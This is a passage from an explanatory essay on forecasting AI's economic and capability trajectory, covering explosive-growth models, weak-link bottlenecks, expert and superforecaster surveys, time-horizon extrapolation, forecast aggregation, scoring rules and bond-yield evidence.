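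Davidson's first argument is historical. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He explains this with a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI workers, which would produce more ideas.

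Economic historians disagree about how reliable the early figures are. The recent figures are more reliable, and they show no acceleration. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He tentatively puts the chance at 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show what the loop requires. In their simplest model, machines do all the work:

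output = A × K^β

Here K is the stock of machines, including computers that run AI workers, A is productivity, and β measures how much output rises when the economy adds machines. Productivity grows through research, so growth also depends on the returns to research, r. For the whole American economy, r is about 0.32, compared with Ho and Whitfill's 1.2 to 1.9 for AI research, so automated research alone would not make productivity accelerate. But the economy can also build more machines, and growth accelerates if β + r exceeds 1.

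While people do most of the work and their number stays fixed, β is about 0.3. Doubling both the machines and the total research ever done then multiplies output by only about 1.5 (2^0.62). If machines did all the work, β could be 1, and the same doubling would multiply output by 2.5. The economy would then have more to invest each time, so each doubling would come sooner than the last. In a review of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

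The low value of r also means that a century of progress would take a lot of research. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain, has recently been about 1% a year in the United States. To fit a century of growth at that rate into a decade, AI and people together would have to raise the total amount of research ever done to about 22 times its present level. If AI's cognitive work really grows twentyfold a year, AI could supply that much thinking within a few years, but many clinical trials and experiments would still take as long as they do now.

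AI workers would also have to be cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that price, growth could exceed 30% a year if the economy invested about a fifth of its output, a normal share for rich countries. But some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, and if those are right, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and future falls in the price of computing, which was halving about every two and a half years.

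Governments could block this, but Erdil and Besiroglu think that is unlikely because the rewards for allowing it would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting some machinery, but smugglers took both abroad.

### When part of the economy becomes free

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes the main economic counter-argument, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

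Jones explains this with "weak links". The space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals failed in the cold, and the quality of its other parts could not make up for that failure. Production similarly depends on many tasks, and the ones that improve slowest limit total output.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Twenty provide one service, 80 make everything else, and people always want the two in the same proportions. AI then makes the service free. If the 20 workers join the other 80, the economy can make 25% more of everything else, and AI can supply 25% more of the service to match, so total output rises by 25%. Output would not rise any further even if AI became a thousand times better at the service, because production of everything else would now be the limit.

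The gain is different if either assumption changes. People may be willing to use more of what is free in place of what is scarce. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed. The freed workers may also be unable to do anything else useful. If s is the sector's share of the economy, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) if the freed workers and machines stay idle

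(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)) if they move to the rest of the economy

The first formula is from *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), and the second follows from Erdil and Besiroglu's model. The table shows the gain from making 20% of the economy free.

| Elasticity of substitution | Freed workers and machines stay idle | They move to the rest of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
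| 0.3 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 95% | 144% |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 or more, no task is essential and the formulas set no limit. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but those figures measure how easily machines replace workers, which is not quite the same as how easily one task replaces another.

The size of the sector matters even more. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making it free would raise output by 2% or less if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 or below. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. But in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, automating 90% of tasks raises output 100-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and workers can move to the remaining tasks. That result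 assumes AI can do unlimited amounts of the automated work. They estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

Each of these gains happens only once, so its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. A 25% gain over 25 years would add less than one percentage point to annual growth. A hundredfold gain in less than about 17 years would mean growth above 30% a year.

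The limit of a quarter also assumes that AI changes nothing in the other 80% of the economy. If AI also automated most of that, the limit would disappear. It could also fail if the free sector improved the others. Research is a small share of the economy, but new ideas can raise productivity everywhere. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model this effect in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

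Jones and Tonetti also let automation speed up research in their simulations, and their results depend mainly on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so some limit outside the model would have to take effect.

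Tasks such as running a kindergarten or comforting a patient with dementia at night might always need people. If such tasks made up 5% of the total, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, automating the rest would raise output about 3.6-fold. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

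Jones and Tonetti call their results speculative and their numbers preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation had spread in the past, a step they describe as "heroic". Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), discusses a version of their fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

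The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says growth would accelerate only after automation had removed the vast majority of weak links. People who predict explosive growth mostly expect AI to remove them soon.

Economic output is also an incomplete measure of how much AI changes the world. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research might give the average person several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to people than faster growth.

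### Forecasts for growth and jobs

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy both overall and assuming AI matched the slow, moderate or rapid scenario by the end of 2030. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the economists' answers for experience and location made little difference.

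The table shows the median forecasts for around 2050. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, overall | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
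| Participation, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Under the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario, the economy of 2050 would be about 25% larger than under their overall forecast. But they were much less certain than the medians alone suggest. In the rapid scenario, the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be 7% or more, and the same chance that it would be 1% or less. The median AI expert gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of 9.3% or more. No group's median was close to 30%.

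The economists expected larger changes in employment. Labor force participation would fall anyway as the population ages, but Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress. Unemployment would be only 6% in that forecast, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. The economists' combined answers imply about a one-in-seven chance that participation falls below 45% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

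The survey may have made people too cautious. Its website prominently displayed past data, which could have pulled forecasts towards historical rates. It also closed in February 2026, before many of that year's advances. Still, respondents to a LEAP survey the same month made nearly the same economic forecasts, even though they thought rapid progress more likely than this sample did.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

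Forecasters might disagree about growth because they expect AI to have different capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different effects. Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mainly about capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this by estimating how much of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share |
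|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement between economists was therefore about the effects of AI. For 2050 the results were almost the same.

The 0.3% is small partly because the economists in this survey agree that even rapid progress would not change growth very much, so it does not show that capability is unimportant. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.4 points. If both instead expected 30% growth with rapid progress, their forecasts would differ by 11 points.

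Each scenario also covers a wide range of capabilities, so two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may have very different machines in mind. The calculation would count this as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because respondents interpreted the scenarios in similar ways in their written explanations. But they acknowledge that their sample may leave out the people in the AI industry with the most extreme views. Beliefs about capability probably matter much more to the disagreement between those people and the economists.

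### What has happened so far

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that someone has paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The odds of success had doubled nearly five times in 13 months.

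This is strong evidence that AI can do more paid work than it could a year earlier, and it weakens the argument that benchmark gains don't carry over to real jobs. But the index still measures capability on self-contained projects with a clear brief, and AI falls short on most of them. A client who can't tell in advance which projects will fail has to check every result.

Studies of young workers, who might feel the effects first, give mixed results. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in their 2025 study. In October, the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen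 more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total employment had not clearly fallen.

Other evidence makes it harder to blame AI. According to a November report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether employers had adopted AI. A general slowdown in hiring could produce much of this pattern.

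Productivity figures show no break with the past. Karger and colleagues put American growth in output per hour at 1.94% a year in 2025, and growth in total factor productivity (TFP) at 0.97%. Information technology arguably added about 0.65 points to annual TFP growth in the late 1990s, and a boost of that size today would raise TFP growth to about 1.6%. The TFP figure is a five-year average, so one good year would hardly move it, and it predates the models of 2026. People also still used AI for only a small share of their work, which Todd put at 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025. Even if AI had halved the time those tasks took, total working time would have fallen by less than 3%.

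### Could the economy give a warning?

Ordinary growth today is weak evidence against explosive growth later, because the weak-link model predicts a long period of ordinary growth before any explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth eventually explodes if machines can do every task and falls to a low rate if they can't, but the two paths look the same for the next 75 years. Economists could not tell from output which path the economy was on until long after the dates of most of today's forecasts had passed.

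The faster simulation is easier to test because it starts with growth of 4.2% a year. Actual growth is about half that, so AI is not yet making the whole economy behave like the computer industry. That could change quickly if automation spread, and several years of growth well above 4% would be a clear sign of the change.

Such a sign might not come before superintelligence. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts two paths. In a "turbocharged economy", increasingly capable AI raises growth in many industries and displaces many workers before any intelligence explosion. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. Forethought thinks people pay too much attention to the silent path, partly because today's systems already seem to it close to being able to change a lot. On the silent path,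 though, hiring and productivity figures would give no warning, and the first evidence would come from inside the AI companies.

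## How forecasters give weight to extreme scenarios

If an intelligence explosion could come without any warning signs in the economy, people who want to prepare for one have to estimate its probability beforehand. There are no past explosions to count, so forecasters extend trends, compare AI with other technologies, run simulations, write scenarios and question panels of experts. Their estimates depend a lot on which methods they use and how they combine the results.

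### Extending a trend

A forecaster who expects time horizons to keep doubling can use this formula:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time in months)

Forecasters can produce an error band by trying a range of doubling times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast from January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40, which correspond to doubling times of roughly seven and four months.

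By March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra thought her forecast was already much too low. But in November Kinniment and colleagues estimated up to 27 hours for the best public models, which is close to her median forecast. METR was using harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

Measurement adds more uncertainty. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, going from the low end to the high end would take about 13 months.

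Equal steps along the trend in AI time horizons may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A trend line that includes the easy stretch may exaggerate how fast models were improving.

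In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that real work is far messier than METR's tasks. He calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizons people infer from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its internal work and 41 times as long as those Google finds. A 33-fold gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the current doubling time, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. A forecaster could therefore predict METR's measurements correctly and still greatly overestimate what AI will do at work.

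An error band is also based on the assumption that the trend will continue. A change in trend can be hard to detect even after it has happened. For example, on one of its measures, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it was unlikely to detect a change even if there was one.

### Comparing AI with past cases

In reference-class forecasting, a forecaster chooses a class of similar cases and asks how often the outcome occurred. If it has never occurred, the forecaster can use Lindy's law, under which the chance that it will happen in the next x years, after t years without it, is x ÷ (t + x).

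The answer depends heavily on which year counts as the start of the effort to build human-level AI. If it is 1956, when the field got its name, researchers have been trying for 70 years, and the chance of success by 2040 is 14 ÷ 84, or 17%. If it is 2012, the year of the deep-learning breakthrough, the chance is 14 ÷ 28, or 50%.

Choosing the reference class is just as difficult. A forecaster who compares AI with electricity and the internet, which did not cause explosive growth, will think explosive growth from AI very unlikely. It will seem much more likely to one who compares AI with farming and industry, which each came before a large and lasting rise in the growth rate. Forecasters can't use the historical record to settle which comparison is better, because that depends on whether AI will be able to replace human labour in general, which they already disagree about.

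### Simulations and the equations behind them

To build a simulation, a modeller writes equations for how AI develops and gives each uncertain quantity a range of values. A computer then runs the model thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges. The share of runs that end in an extreme outcome is the model's estimate of that outcome's probability.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an influential early model that Cotra built in 2020. The model estimated when developers would have enough computing power to match a biological benchmark, usually the human brain, and gave a median date of about 2050 for AGI. Later analysts put newer data into similar models and got dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, and even modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the forecast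 date by decades.

The choice of equations can matter even more than the ranges. Suppose a modeller draws the returns to research, r, uniformly between 1.2 and 1.9, the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. The table shows how often the simple growth model would then produce accelerating progress on a fixed number of chips.

| What research needs | r must exceed | Share of runs that accelerate |
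|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 1 | 100% |
| Two-thirds labour, one-third compute | 1.5 | 57% |
| Equal parts labour and compute | 2 | 0% |

Running the simulation more times would not make any of these percentages more reliable, because nearly all the uncertainty is about which row is right. A modeller who gave the three rows equal weight would get 52%. However, few people who quote a simulation's result account for the chance that its equations are wrong.

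Other researchers can at least test a published model. METR mentions that one of its staff has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, which makes it easier to see which assumptions most affect the predicted dates.

### Detailed stories

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for people to think about how they would respond. *AI 2027* is the best-known example, and LEAP's three descriptions of 2030 are shorter ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends using forecasts mainly for this kind of planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the paper argues that governments should prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way.

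Detail can mislead forecasters because it makes a story more convincing but less likely. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a break would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, but the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, because every future with both events includes the break.

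The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance. This is the main argument for giving extreme scenarios little weight, since an intelligence explosion requires AI to take over most research, the returns to research to stay high, and compute and data not to run short. But one step may make others more likely. An AI that had taken over most research might also find ways to use less compute. If each step had a 95% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the ten-step scenario would have a 60% chance.

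People who favour wide tails point out that an extreme outcome could happen in several ways. If there were five independent routes to it, each with a 10% chance of working, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one worked. If all five depended on the same thing, such as whether AI can learn research judgement, that chance could be as low as 10%.

One argument for giving weight to extreme scenarios is that forecasters should allow for errors in their models. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 0.1% chance. A forecaster who is 90% confident in the model, and who would give the outcome a 5% chance if the model were wrong, should give it 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. That is almost six times the model's figure, and most of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. The argument is sound, but it does not make every extreme outcome plausible, because the forecaster still needs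 a reason for the 5%.

AI's recent record gives some support for putting substantial weight on extremely fast progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one in September. A single miss like this would be weak evidence, but he calls AI an anomaly because methods that work well in other fields have underestimated its progress year after year. He adds that some of the experts he spoke to don't think there is a problem.

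### A worked mixture

In a mixture forecast, the forecaster gives weights to several possible futures instead of choosing one. The following example uses invented weights, starts from a time horizon of 27 hours and looks 12 months ahead.

| Path | Weight | Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 20% | 7 months | 89 hours | 18 hours |
| Current trend | 70% | 3.6 months | 272 hours | 190 hours |
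| Faster | 10% | 1.8 months | 2,743 hours | 274 hours |

Each path is defensible. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the companies' compute. That had not happened by November, but it still might. In the faster path, the pace doubles again, perhaps because AI does more of the research.

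The median of the mixture is 272 hours, or about seven working weeks, because the slower path has only 20% of the probability and the current trend has the next 70%. The mean is about 482 hours, which doesn't match the forecast for any of the three paths. More than half of that mean comes from the faster path, which has a 10% chance.

The median is better for someone who wants a single estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. It is the same whether the faster path leads to 2,743 hours or a million. The mean is right when costs or benefits grow in proportion to the horizon. If METR paid a fixed amount per hour of human work in its new test tasks, and needed tasks as long as the horizon, its expected bill would be proportional to the mean. Either number would be of little use to a government deciding whether to prepare for AI that can do a year's work unsupervised, because it needs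 to know the chance of a horizon that long, which is 10%.

The mean is also very sensitive to the weight on the faster path, which is the hardest weight to justify. Each percentage point moved to it from the other two paths adds about 25 hours. Lowering its chance from 10% to 2% would reduce the mean to about 280 hours and leave the median unchanged. Averaging the number of doublings instead of the number of hours gives 274 hours, almost the same as the median. The mean is therefore large because a few extra doublings multiply the hours, rather than because of a strong belief that progress will speed up.

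A real mixture would also put an error band around each path. Without those bands, this one has an implausible gap between 272 and 2,743 hours.

### What a panel's answer can hide

Expert panels draw on knowledge that no model contains, but their answers depend on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and others, the AI researchers surveyed gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the dates were 2037 and 2116. Machines that did every task better than people could presumably also do every job, so the 69-year gap between the 50% dates is hard to explain except by the wording.

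Forecasters may also tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an analysis that makes this claim, but the evidence is limited. LEAP's median of 2050 was 24 years ahead. On Metaculus, however, the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, or from about 50 years ahead to about 7. Metaculus has to use a precise definition of AGI that someone can check, and that definition is probably easier to meet than what most people mean by AGI.

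Once the answers are in, the organisers have to combine them. Suppose five people give an extreme outcome probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. These are three common ways to summarise them:

| Method | Result | If the 40% were 80% | If one of the 1%s were 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Mean | 9.8% | 17.8% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 5.1% | 1.5% |

The last method converts each probability into odds (40% becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

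The median gives almost no weight to the fifth person's answer, which is sensible if the 40% is likely to be a mistake or a misreading of the question. The mean is right if each of the five people is equally likely to have the correct view, because it weights their answers equally. The geometric mean of odds is a compromise that responds strongly to confident answers, whether high or low. One person who gives a tiny probability can therefore pull it down sharply, and a single answer of zero would make the result zero.

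The same panel could truthfully report a chance of 1 in 50 or 1 in 10, depending on whether it used the median or the mean. The LEAP figures for the Technological Richter Scale are means, so a minority with very high expectations can raise them. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's other results are medians, which barely reflect such a minority.

Pooling experts' forecasts also widens the range of outcomes. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. If everyone's uncertainty were bell-shaped, that much disagreement would make the pooled forecast about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's. Disagreement alone would then raise the chance of an extreme outcome from 2% in the typical expert's forecast to about 7% in the pooled forecast, even if no single expert's forecast had a wide tail.

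### Why scores do little to correct extreme forecasts

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, often measured by the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 5%. A forecaster who gives it 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. One who gives it 1% underestimates the risk fivefold, but has an expected score of 0.0491, only about 3% worse. The expected penalty for an error is the square of its size in percentage points, so forecasting 1% when the true chance is 5% is penalized no more than forecasting 46% when the true chance is 50%.

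The better forecaster may also have to wait a long time to come out ahead. On any one question, there is a 95% chance that the event doesn't happen and the overconfident forecaster, who said 1%, gets the better score. That forecaster still has a 60% chance of being ahead after ten independent questions, and a 36% chance after twenty. Panels rarely ask twenty independent questions about extreme outcomes, and many of those they do ask will not have answers until 2040 or 2050.

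The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, penalises false confidence more. In the same example, the person who said 1% would score about 21% worse on average. But someone who said 0% and was wrong would get an infinitely bad score, and the organisers would still have to wait for rare events to happen.

Prediction markets have a similar problem with outcomes decades away. Traders can't use the money they bet for anything else in the meantime, so few people trade and a rich trader can move the price. A good record on short-term questions is therefore weak evidence that someone's estimate of 1% or 10% for an unprecedented event is right.

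### What panels expect from automated AI research

LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI's effect on AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's published summary has forecasts of several things that might change if AI took over that research, but no direct probability that it will.

| Median expert forecast | Recent figure | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million | $32 million |
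| Share of new staff at large technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | | 7.8% |
| Capacity of very large data centres worldwide | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts | |

These medians imply steady growth of about 17% a year in data-centre capacity and about 7% a year in company value per employee. If AI could replace most researchers within five years, value per employee would probably rise much faster, unless competition drove down profits.

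The panel also estimated when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. An early date would suggest that AI could do most of the work of running a large business, although investors sometimes value tiny companies very highly because their founders are famous.

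METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a more direct estimate, from a pilot that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, which would make progress three times as fast. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

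The organisers then asked what would change these answers. When participants assumed that models outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters had apparently doubted that models would reach this level, since their median came close to the experts' once they assumed it. Assuming a superhuman score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected one.

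The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. They were asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took rapid acceleration to imply AGI, whereas superforecasters thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent most of the effects.

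With only eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest answers, so one or two people changing their answers could shift it a lot. METR warns that some of the combined figures are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* still cites the 20% and 8%, which shows how few direct estimates exist. The forecasts also predate METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled from a level already above the pilot's baseline, so a threefold acceleration now looks more likely than it did to most participants.

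### Risks that depend on the scenario

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
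| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get an overall probability, a forecaster multiplies the risk in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adds the results. If someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance and applies the slow scenario's risk to everything else, their estimate of the overall risk by 2050 would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. More than half of that would come from the less likely scenario, much as the faster path supplied most of the mean in the mixture. A forecast that considered only the more likely scenario would put the risk at 1%.

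Forecasts of smaller harms depend less on the scenario. The median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, up from about $21 billion in 2025. Losses would therefore more than double even with slow progress, which accounts for about half of the increase expected with rapid progress.

Two conditional forecasts can differ for reasons other than the effect of the condition. In Alexander's example, voters may throw out a government because the economy is bad, and the economy may stay bad afterwards even if the new government did nothing to harm it. Similarly, rapid AI progress might be more likely if companies race each other and governments regulate little, and those conditions would themselves add to the risk. Slowing progress without changing those conditions might then reduce the risk by less than fivefold.

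One way to avoid this problem is to specify the other conditions too, and change only one. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but feasible for AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can make causal forecasts. Researchers can return to a saved position in the game, change one thing and see what happens. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI models were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones.

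### Reading expectations from interest rates

Investors' behaviour might reveal what they expect from AI without anyone having to ask them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the reasons people have to save. Someone who expects AI to make them much richer has less need to put money aside, and so does someone who expects AI to kill everyone. In either case lenders would demand a higher return. A standard approximation is:

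real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction − allowance for uncertainty

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. The number γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by two percentage points.

In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the theory behind this conclusion because economic growth "is not really one thing".

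Even if the theory is right, long-term interest rates are weak evidence about small probabilities. Suppose investors see a 5% chance that, within 30 years, AI will either kill them or make them so rich that a bond's payment is worth nothing to them. They would pay 5% less for a 30-year bond, which would raise its yield by only about 0.17 percentage points. A 20% chance would add about 0.7 points and a 50% chance about 2.3. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is likely soon, but they are compatible with investors giving it a 5% or 10% chance.

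Changes in interest rates when news arrives could be more informative. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American government bond yields before and after 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest when Metaculus users had moved their forecast date for AGI earlier, and they did not depend on any one, two or three releases.

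Investors thus seem to take AI news seriously, but yields fell, while the simple theory predicts that good news about growth should raise them. Under that theory, the fall would mean that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It would be odd for evidence of faster AI progress to do either.

Other explanations fit the data. AI might mainly enrich people who already own shares and save most of what they earn, and their savings would push bond yields down. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that falling yields need not mean lower expectations of growth. For example, good news about AI could improve the government's future finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right, so nobody can yet turn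 these movements in yields into a probability.

Investment in AI is another indirect forecast. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure by 2025, which suggests that they expect large returns. But a company might also spend that much because it fears falling behind. The companies that invest the most also often make the boldest predictions, so their spending and their forecasts are not independent evidence.

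### The slow tail

Extreme outcomes also include progress much slower than the central forecast. Companies might run short of chips or money, governments might restrict AI, or developers might agree to pause.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what a shortage of compute could do. Time horizons and the compute used for AI research both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, better algorithms also come from compute, because researchers need it for experiments. This leads to a simple rule:

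future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

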